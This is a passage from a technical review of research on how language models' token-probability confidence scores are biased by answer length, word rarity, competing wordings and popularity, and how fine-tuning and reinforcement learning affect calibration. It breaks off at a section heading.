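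In translation, the correction raised the PRR of the summed score from 0.35 to 0.44 on average, and that of the averaged score from 0.42 to 0.47. The largest gains came where the summed score had done worst. When Llama translated from Finnish, the summed score's PRR rose from 0.19 to 0.47. But the averaged score had a PRR of 0.52 in that case without any correction, so dividing by length worked better than fitting a line.

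The arithmetic results show that a score's dependence on length isn't always a fault. Longer solutions were wrong more often, so the summed score was appropriately lower for them, and correcting it for length did not improve it. The averaged score was higher for longer solutions, and correcting it raised its PRR from about 0.28 to 0.37.

The correction only improves the ranking of outputs. A residual of −2 is not a probability, so a system that needs calibrated confidence must still convert it into one. A straight line also does not always fit best. With Llama's translations, a quadratic curve worked slightly better than a line for the summed score but clearly worse for the averaged one. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a line may be inadequate for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty may rise and fall within an output.

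### Why later tokens are more probable

Averaged scores can also rise with length because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that the average log probability of a token rises with its position in the output and with its distance from the last punctuation mark. They attribute the first trend to the growing context, since each token narrows down what can follow. Some of that trend might instead come from other differences between long and short outputs, since only long outputs have a 300th token. Shi, Cui and colleagues compensate by multiplying each token's probability by a weight that shrinks with both its position and its distance from the end of the last sentence.

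The same pattern distorts the selection of training data. To teach a model to reason, developers often collect solutions written by stronger models and keep those to which their own model gives the highest average log probability, assuming these suit it best. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, tested this method on 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems, written by four larger models and scored by a base model with 4 billion parameters. The method favoured solutions with long reasoning steps. Total length had a much weaker effect.

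Wang and colleagues trace this to the first token of each step, which is usually improbable because a solution can continue in many directions at that point. In a long step, this one low value has less influence on the average. They compare two steps that both begin with "Wait":

| Step length | Log probability of first token | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tokens | −6.32 | −1.86 |
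| 58 tokens | −6.68 | −0.41 |

The first token can't fully explain the gap between these two steps, since most of it remains when that token is excluded, with averages of about −1.49 and −0.30. The later tokens of the long step were also much more probable, which fits the finding that probability rises with distance from punctuation. The two steps have almost the same summed log probability, about −24, although one is more than four times as long, so nearly all of the additional tokens must have been close to certain.

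Correcting for the first tokens was still useful. Wang and colleagues tried leaving them out of the average and using a regression to remove the effect of their share of all tokens. Models trained on the solutions selected in these ways were on average about 6% and 9% more accurate, respectively, than models trained on those selected by an earlier method. In this study the model scored text by other models, and the effect may be larger or smaller when a model scores its own answers.

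### Labels of different lengths

Length can also distort a choice from a fixed list if the options have different numbers of tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this in text classification. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted Yahoo questions by topic, multiplying each label's token probabilities made it choose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging them made it choose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the label's average whatever the question is about.

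Suppose the tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.99, and "Health" is a single token with a probability of 0.20. Multiplying the token probabilities gives "Business & Finance" a score of 0.045, which is lower than the score for "Health", but taking their geometric mean gives it 0.35, which is higher. Neither calculation accounts for how probable each label would be if the question had no content.

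Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore compute the averaged probability of each label twice, once for the real question and once for meaningless inputs such as an empty string or "Lorem ipsum", and divide the first by the second. If "Business & Finance" scores 0.33 on the meaningless inputs and "Health" scores 0.10, the ratios are 1.1 and 2.0. The method chooses "Health" because the real question doubles its score and hardly changes the score of "Business & Finance".

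They tested five models on eight classification datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt, and on three sets of multiple-choice questions whose options the prompt did not list. They measured performance with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight, here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages over the five models:

| Score | Classification | Multiple choice |
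|---|---|---|
| Product | 49.0 | 43.7 |
| Average | 49.3 | 46.4 |
| Product, divided by score on meaningless inputs | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| Average, divided by score on meaningless inputs | 59.4 | 50.4 |

Averaging alone made almost no difference in classification, since it replaced one bias with another. Dividing without averaging did very badly. On meaningless inputs, a long label has a tiny product of token probabilities, and dividing by it gave long labels the highest scores almost regardless of the question. Only combining the two improved classification substantially.

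The division also removes any preference for familiar labels, so the improvement isn't all due to length. The combined method did worse than the plain scores on some datasets with few labels. On AG News, which has four, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.0 with the combined method and 85.3 with averaging alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that five examples can show the model all four labels, which leaves little bias to correct. The combined method had the lowest expected calibration error for this model, though its higher accuracy may partly explain this. It can't be applied to free-form answers, because it needs a fixed list of options to compare.

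### When longer answers are wrong more often

In reasoning tasks, wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a score that depends on length can predict errors well even if the token probabilities add little information. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) tested three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Depending on the benchmark, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

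Researchers compare only answers of similar length to measure how much a score contributes beyond length. Braun and colleagues divided each model's responses to each benchmark into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Li and colleagues did the same with four groups in each of 20 test settings, one for each combination of two models, two kinds of multi-agent system and five benchmarks.

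| Study | Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Li and colleagues | Summed log probability | 0.621 | 0.584 |
| Li and colleagues | Averaged log probability | 0.560 | 0.579 |
| Braun and colleagues | Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Braun and colleagues | Averaged log probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |

In both studies, token count predicted errors better than the likelihood scores in the table. In the multi-agent systems, the summed score had a much higher AUROC than the averaged score over all answers, but the two were almost equal within groups of answers of similar length. The averaged score had tended to give long answers more confidence, although they were wrong more often. It improved within the groups because comparing answers of similar length removed most of this bias.

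The averaged score did much better in the reasoning models that Braun and colleagues tested, and it lost little when they controlled for length. These models' token probabilities therefore contain information about correctness that length does not. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Grouping does not fully remove the effect of length, because answers within a group still vary in length. Length alone kept an AUROC of 0.560 with four groups and 0.524, close to chance, with ten. Some of the 0.584 that the summed score kept in the multi-agent systems may therefore still come from length.

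Controlling for length can also remove useful information. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning and more errors, so length is partly a sign of difficulty and can help someone decide which answers to check. The figures for all answers show how well a score would work on similar questions. The figures within length groups better show what the token probabilities add, but they understate the practical value of a score that depends on length. According to Braun and colleagues, other researchers have found that reasoning length is a competitive confidence score in models trained to reason.

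However, length is a useful sign only while it reflects difficulty. Braun and colleagues showed this with 24 easy questions, such as "What color is snow?". They filled the reasoning of the model Gemma 4 with the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., sometimes up to 20,000 tokens, and followed it with the same answer each time. They checked that this answer remained the model's first choice, so its correctness could not change. The summed uncertainty kept rising as they added numbers, while the averaged uncertainty moved towards the average for the counting sequence, whose tokens are very predictable. No real response looks like this, but the experiment shows that length can change both scores without any change in difficulty or correctness. A threshold chosen for one style of answer may therefore fail if a new prompt or model produces longer answers.

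### Marking errors that depend on length

Santilli and colleagues showed that AUROC can mislead when errors in marking answers and confidence scores both depend on answer length. For example, a program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer may mark a correct answer wrong because it is much longer than the reference.

Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 35 in each group are correct. A score that ranks short answers above long ones can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the marking program accepts all the correct short answers but wrongly rejects 14 of the 35 correct long ones. It then marks 35 short answers and 21 long ones as correct, and the AUROC of the same score rises to 0.64. For the same reason, an averaged likelihood that favours long answers would seem worse than it is.

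This problem is unlikely to explain the results for reasoning models and multi-agent systems. Braun and colleagues marked only the final answer extracted from each response, so the length of the explanation had little influence on the mark. Li and colleagues did the same, except on programming tasks, where they ran the code. They also marked the short-answer questions under seven definitions of correctness, and their method, which combines the summed scores of all the agents' responses, came first under every one.

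The risk is greater for translation and summarisation, where the researchers depend on automatic metrics. Vashurin and colleagues used three such metrics for translation. The correction helped with all three, so its benefit doesn't depend on the length bias of any one metric, but the size of the benefit varied a good deal. For the summed score, PRR rose by 0.09 with two of the metrics and by 0.18 with the third.

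### The dispute over normalising

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise at all. According to Li and colleagues, Aichberger and colleagues found in 2024 that length normalisation makes likelihood scores worse at predicting errors, even when responses vary greatly in length. Li and colleagues agree and use summed scores in their own method. Vashurin and colleagues consider both versions biased and correct both. Their results, together with those of Li and colleagues, suggest that the better choice depends on the task:

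| Task | Measure | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | PRR | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Summarisation | PRR | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Arithmetic | PRR | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multi-agent systems, all answers | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Multi-agent systems, within length groups | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The averaged score did better in translation, where length had little to do with quality, and slightly better in summarisation, where longer outputs were somewhat better. The summed score did better in arithmetic and in the multi-agent systems, where longer answers were wrong more often. It did better in 19 of the 20 multi-agent settings.

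Li and colleagues argue against normalising partly because their own method's AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.700 when they rebuilt it with averaged scores. But both figures cover answers of all lengths, so the difference could come from the information in length itself and doesn't show that summing makes better use of the token probabilities. Another of their tests supports this reading. They used logistic regression to predict correctness from length, then added one likelihood score at a time. The summed and averaged scores raised the AUROC by almost the same amount, 0.018 and 0.019, and each gain was statistically significant in only 5 of the 20 settings.

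A developer with a few hundred marked answers from the task can therefore avoid the choice by including length as a separate variable and fitting its weight on those answers. Without marked answers, the safer choice depends on whether long answers in that task are more likely to be wrong.

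## Studies of common words and popular answers

Two answers of the same length can have very different likelihoods even when a model has equally good grounds for both. Suppose a doctor asks a model what is wrong with a patient who has had a heart attack. The model could answer "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, but the second is rarer in ordinary text and will usually have a lower likelihood. The two names also split the probability between them, so each has less than it would if it were the only name. If the patient instead has a rare disease that hardly appears in the model's training data, the model may name a better-known disease.

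Rare words and competing names make correct answers look doubtful, while a bias toward well-known names could make wrong answers look certain. These three effects are easy to confuse because correcting for one often changes the others.

### Rare words in matched sentences

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, measured how much rare words lower a sentence's likelihood. They started from BLiMP, a test that covers 67 kinds of English grammar contrast. Each item pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The researchers generated 1,000 new pairs of each kind at each of three levels of word frequency. They kept the contrast and changed the nouns, verbs and adjectives, which gave sentences such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist". A model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence the higher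 probability. These are the averages for seven base models:

| Vocabulary | Uses per million words | Pairs right | Word combinations not found in a large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 to 300 | 77.5% | 17.7% |
| Rare | 0.3 to 1.6 | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| Very rare | 0.02 to 0.16 | 76.0% | 86.3% |

The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, making a typical word about 13 times less probable and a six-word sentence about five million times less probable. Yet the share of pairs that a model got right fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Rare words lower the scores of both sentences in a pair, so most of the effect cancels when a program compares them, but not when a system applies one threshold to answers that contain different words.

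White and Arase chose the vocabulary themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that rare words lower likelihood. It can't show how much of the drop comes from rarity alone, because the sentences also became stranger (see the last column of the table), and a model should give a lower probability to an odd combination of words even if each word is common.

Rare words did lower accuracy on some contrasts. One kind of sentence pair tests whether a model knows which verbs can be passive, as in "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". To get this right, the model has to know that "flounce" normally takes no object. On one set of these pairs, accuracy was 14 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Three native English speakers also did worse on contrasts of this sort, and often said they didn't know the words. So a low score for a rare word sometimes reflects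 real ignorance of the word, and a correction that removed all effects of word frequency would remove that information too.

### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for the effect of token frequency inside the network. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs. The more evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, the closer its prediction came to these overall frequencies. This is sensible under log loss, because without useful context the best prediction for each token is its overall frequency.

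The researchers then looked for neurons, the units of the network, that control this behaviour. They fixed one neuron in the final layer at its average activity and measured how much the log loss changed. They repeated the measurement while cancelling any change in the logits proportional to the logarithm of token frequency. If the effect mostly disappeared, the neuron had been working through token frequency.

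A change of this kind has a simple form. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the model's probability for token *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* the token's overall frequency. Adding λ ln *f<sub>i</sub>* to every logit gives

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, f_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j \, f_j^{\lambda}}.$$

A positive λ raises the probability of common tokens, while a negative one favours rare tokens. The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely lowers the probability of common tokens, even though it moves predictions towards overall token frequencies. They infer that the model otherwise gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency justifies. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and an uncertain model gives it a probability of 8%, lowering that probability brings the prediction closer to the true frequency.

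The neuron acts as a hedge, raising the loss when the model's top prediction is right. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in two Pythia models and in GPT-2 Small, all with about a billion parameters or fewer. Because they changed one neuron and nothing else, their results are direct causal evidence about how these models set token probabilities. The results don't show whether answers made of common words are more often wrong.

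### Several wordings of one answer

Wordings can compete even if all the words are common. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model might give "bathtub" a probability of 0.40, "a bathtub" 0.20, "puddle" 0.03 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. Most of the probability goes to some kind of bath, but a program that compares only the listed options will choose "puddle".

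Semantic confidence avoids this problem when a model answers freely. But in a multiple-choice test that scores the text of each option, only the listed wording counts, so an option with many common synonyms is at a disadvantage.

A small change in wording can greatly change the probability a language model assigns to an answer. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete "The bar closed because". The ending "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" had one of about −20. The second is roughly 55 times less probable, although it explains the closing just as well.

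### Dividing by a score without the question

Two well-known corrections compare an answer's probability with the probability it would have had without the specific question. Zhao and colleagues published one of them in 2021 for tasks with a fixed set of labels. It adjusts the scores so that all labels are equally likely when the input has no content. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense later did the same for labels of different lengths.

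Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.40 for one review, but 0.75 and 0.25 for an empty review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty review gives 0.8 and 1.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.33 and 0.67, so the corrected answer is "negative".

Holtzman and colleagues extended the idea to questions that each have their own options. They divide the probability of an option after the full question by its probability after a short phrase typical of the task:

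$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{task phrase})}.$$

For the question about the bar, the task phrase is just "because". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Ending | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 |
| it was 3 AM | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| it was 3:30 AM | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 | 100 |

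The first ending is the most probable, but it would be fairly probable after any "because". The other two both become 100 times more probable when the context mentions the bar. Their ratios are the same because the rarer wording is less probable by the same factor in both columns. GPT-3's actual probabilities were also higher for "it was crowded", and the division reversed the order.

These ratios can exceed 1, so they can help a program choose between options but, like length-corrected scores, they aren't probabilities.

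### Results of the division

Holtzman and colleagues tested several scores on 16 multiple-choice test sets, without solved examples in the prompt. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, dividing gave the best accuracy or tied for it on 10 of the 16. The results varied widely, as five of the sets show:

| Test | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
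| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Dividing by an answer's probability without its context fails on ARC Easy because many correct answers are stock phrases from science lessons, and the division penalises phrases that are probable even without the question. It fails on HellaSwag because many wrong options fit the topic but are odd in themselves. Their low probability without the passage helps identify them as wrong, and the division removes that information.

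Holtzman and colleagues compared their correction with Zhao and colleagues' content-free method in two sizes of GPT-3, using the five test sets for which both groups had results. The Holtzman correction was more accurate in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sentiment classification with the largest model, where it scored 71.4% and the content-free method scored 75.8%.

The same division also removes the penalty for rare words, so better accuracy doesn't show that competition between wordings caused the earlier errors. Holtzman and colleagues therefore built a version of COPA without this competition by reversing each question. For example, the model scored the ending "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the ending was the same for every option, no option could lose probability to another wording of itself.

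All three scores gave the same answers on the reversed questions, and Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason the two plain scores had done worse. But the options in each reversed question shared one ending, with the same length and prior probability, so the scores had to agree whatever had caused the earlier gap. If competition were the main cause, removing it should have made plain sequence probability more accurate. Accuracy rose in four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversing a question also makes some sentences less natural, which may have hidden a benefit, but this test gives little support to competition as the main cause.

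### Concentrating probability on the listed options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could change a model's choice at all. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for all other text. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, competition can't change the choice if

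$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x),$$

where the sum covers the listed options and ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> are the two most probable. If the two options had 0.40 and 0.25 instead, the remaining 0.35 would exceed the gap of 0.15, and competition might matter.

The simplest way to raise the total on the listed options is to show them in the prompt. With one solved example and options labelled by letter, the total came close to 100% in all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. If competition had been holding accuracy back, accuracy should have risen too. The researchers used three prompt formats and up to eight solved examples, then correlated the total probability on the options with accuracy:

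| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (base) | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| OPT 30B (base) | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.42 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The base models curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when the prompt left out the answer options, which was also when they assigned those options the least probability. They handled lists of lettered options badly, perhaps because such lists are unlike most text. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training on instructions, needed to see the options to do well.

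On MMLU, showing the answer options without the question raised their total probability from about 0 to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question raised the total probability by 3 points and accuracy by 12. A prompt can thus make the allowed answers much more probable without making the model much better at choosing between them.

Changing a prompt changes more than the total probability, so these correlations don't measure the effect of competition alone. They do show that removing competition doesn't guarantee better answers. Dividing by the prior always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

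Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that dividing by an answer's probability after the task phrase creates a new bias against answers that fit many questions. Suppose "gravity" has a probability of 0.50 after a science question and 0.10 after the task phrase, while "magnetism" has 0.06 and 0.01. The ratios are 5 and 6, so "magnetism" scores higher, although "gravity" was more than eight times as probable after the question. "Gravity" has a high probability after the task phrase partly because it is the answer to many science questions.

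### Popularity and confidence in wrong answers

A name can be common because the person or place is famous, and a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a famous director and be confident in the answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with six instruct models, using almost 11,000 questions about film directors, 2,157 about song performers and 13,309 about basketball players' birthplaces. They excluded three of the models from the basketball results because those models got nearly every question wrong.

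The researchers defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place. They also measured co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. Co-occurrence matters because a model may, for example, name a film's producer instead of its director.

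Famous people tend to co-occur with more things, so the researchers used partial correlations, which measure the link between confidence and one factor after removing the influence of the others. These are the ranges over the models, for wrong answers only:

| Questions | Popularity of the answer | Co-occurrence with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Films (6 models) | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Songs (6 models) | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
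| Basketball (3 models) | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

On questions about films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. The answer's popularity had a weaker link to confidence, which was slightly negative in ChatGPT (here GPT-3.5 Turbo). On basketball, both links were close to zero. Ni and colleagues explain that players and their birthplaces rarely appear in the same article, and that the models mostly named the same few big cities, so neither measure varied enough to have much effect. This is plausible, but it means the basketball questions provide little evidence about either factor.

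The film answers also fit poorly with the idea that models replace the right answer with a more famous one. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, it typically chose an obscure one, with pages in a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the true director. ChatGPT got 94% of the film questions right, so its few mistakes may be unusual, but the other models show a related pattern. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, the median wrong answer was less popular than the median right one. The exception was ChatGPT on basketball, where its wrong answers were larger cities than its right ones.

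Popularity and co-occurrence are therefore signs that an answer is right, even if they also go with confidence in some wrong ones. Ni and colleagues used them to correct confidence. They trained a small neural network on marked answers to predict correctness from the model's confidence and these popularity measures. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. To find out what caused this, they trained the same network again with fewer inputs:

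| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Network with confidence only | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Network with confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.877 |

Nearly all of the fall in ECE came from fitting confidence to graded answers, which needs no information about popularity. The same is probably true of most of the fall in average confidence on wrong answers, from 0.765 to 0.254, because a standard method that rescales confidence alone lowered it to 0.305.

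Adding co-occurrence improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. This gain held when the researchers kept the original mix of right and wrong answers, and part of it remained when they applied a network trained on one model or question type to another. But counting the articles that mention both a film and a director is close to looking up the answer. The median count was between 0 and 2 for wrong film answers, compared with 9 to 24 for right ones. The ranking may therefore have improved because the counts provided new evidence about the facts, rather than because the network corrected a bias towards famous names. When the models estimated popularity and co-occurrence themselves, without Wikipedia, the improvement was much smaller.

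### Making every wrong option famous

A multiple-choice test gives researchers control over popularity, because they can choose the wrong options. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this with a test called PopMCQ. They took 12,210 questions with known answers, asked GPT-4o for 20 wrong answers to each, and measured the popularity of every answer by Wikipedia page views. Then they built several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. These are the averages for 22 open models on four datasets:

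| Wrong options | Accuracy | Correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 0.19 |

The correlation of −0.88, which Abdallah and colleagues treat as evidence of a strong bias, follows from their study's design. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, every mistake is a choice of a more popular option. If the four levels of popularity were the same in every question, a model that got 44% of the questions right and spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options would have a correlation of −0.91, even though popularity had no influence on its answers. For the same reason, the fact that 99.8% of mistakes on questions the models could answer without options went to a more popular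 option is not evidence of bias either.

Accuracy is a fairer test. If famous wrong options drew models away from the correct answer, accuracy should have fallen in the second row, but it rose slightly, by 1.3 points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could hide a real bias towards famous names, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

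The comparison with less popular wrong options is weaker than it looks because the researchers used random wrong options when a question didn't have enough less popular ones. The low correlation of 0.19 suggests that this happened often, since a full set of less popular options would also automatically produce a strong positive correlation.

The researchers also report that 29% of the mistakes with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right with less popular ones. They take this as proof that popularity caused those mistakes, which make up 14.8% of all answers. But 13.8% of all answers were wrong with the popular options and right with random ones, so almost any change to the options may flip many answers.

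### What the selection rates show

Another measure in PopMCQ, the share of choices that fall in the more popular half of the four options, could still reveal a bias. When all the wrong options are more popular than the right one, that half contains two of the three wrong options. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong on 69% of the questions in one dataset. If it had spread its mistakes evenly across the three wrong options, 46% of all its choices (two-thirds of 69%) would have been in the popular half. The reported figure is 66%, which looks like a strong bias towards the most popular options.

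There is reason to doubt this figure. The model's accuracy was 31%, so the right answer and the two most popular options together account for 97% of its choices, leaving only 3% for the remaining wrong option. The two rates also add up to between 97% and 99% for all 22 models on the largest dataset. One of them, Gemma 3 1B, was right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If its published rate is correct, it chose the right answer, which was the least popular option, a quarter of the time, but almost never chose the next least popular. A model that was only guessing is unlikely to do that. The published rate more likely counts nearly every mistake as a popular choice, which would make it almost the same as the error rate.

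The figures for the leading commercial models have a worse problem. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Abdallah and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.7% and a selection rate of 50.5%, which add up to 109.2%. Under their definitions, no choice can count towards both, so the total can't exceed 100%.

Better evidence comes from a version in which the right answer was "None of the above". Each question had one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. The models chose the popular one 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time, which leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure option. The design does not force the popular option to beat the obscure ones, so the difference may reflect a modest preference for famous names. However, GPT-4o had rated the more popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible, which may also explain the difference.

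In these tests, average confidence barely varied with popularity, staying between 0.52 and 0.57 whether the chosen option was obscure, moderately well known or famous. The models were far too confident in famous options because those options were rarely right.

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one. But in that condition, someone who always picked the least popular option would score 100% without reading the question. With random wrong options, accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Even this smaller gain may come from how the test was built, because most of the right answers were fairly obscure and the researchers had asked GPT-4o to include well-known names among the wrong ones.

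### Whether popularity is a cause

Ni and colleagues state that their results are correlational. They observed the models' answers without changing anything, so a third factor could explain the link between co-occurrence and confidence. For instance, a film's producer appears in many articles about the film, but is also a more reasonable guess for its director than a stranger. A model could be confident in that guess because it is reasonable, rather than because the two names often appear together.

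Because PopMCQ is an experiment, the options would have caused any difference in accuracy between its versions. But replacing an obscure name with a famous one also changes how well the name fits the question. A test of popularity alone would have to keep the question and options fixed and change only how often each name appeared in the model's training text. Researchers could do that by training models on text about invented people, in which some names appear many times and others only once, and then asking about facts that the text never gave.

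## Training experiments: how confidence moves on right and wrong answers

In a training experiment, researchers train a model further and measure the same score before and after. This gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished models. It can also show whether training raises confidence only on right answers or on wrong ones too.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. OpenAI tested both versions on part of MMLU and plotted the probability the model gave each answer letter against how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

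A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse calibration, because the two versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested. The plots don't show which part of post-training caused it, and OpenAI discloses little about the method beyond reinforcement learning from human feedback and rewards from a set of safety classifiers. The plots also don't show whether GPT-4 still ranked its answers well. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their own chatbot's calibration by dividing its logits by 2.5, so a badly calibrated model's scores may still be useful.

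### What the training objectives favour

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the log loss of a target answer *y*:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where π is the model's probability. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is B for 70% of them and A for the rest. Because log loss is lowest at the true frequency, SFT pulls *p*, the model's probability for B, towards 0.7.

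Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises the expected reward of the model's own outputs:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)],$$

where *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. On the same questions, the expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. It is highest at *p* = 1, so the best policy is to answer B every time with full certainty. Confidence in B then rises on the questions where B is wrong as well as on those where it is right. One minus this reward is the average absolute error, which also favours full certainty.

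Most of the RLVR experiments on confidence use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* answers to each question, and the program computes an advantage for each answer *i* from its reward *r<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\bigl(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\bigr),$$

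where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping removes any gain from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero. The algorithm therefore does nothing about the questions on which the model is most consistently wrong.

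Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before DPO, β is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it falls by the same amount if the preferred response becomes 100 times more probable and the rejected one doesn't change, or if the preferred response becomes 10 times less probable and the rejected one 1,000 times less probable.

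Based on these objectives, Xie and colleagues argue that only SFT should produce calibrated confidence, because neither reinforcement learning nor DPO fits probabilities to frequencies. They expect DPO to make models overconfident in preferred outputs, but with long responses, DPO often makes the preferred output less probable.

### Responses that gain probability without being targets

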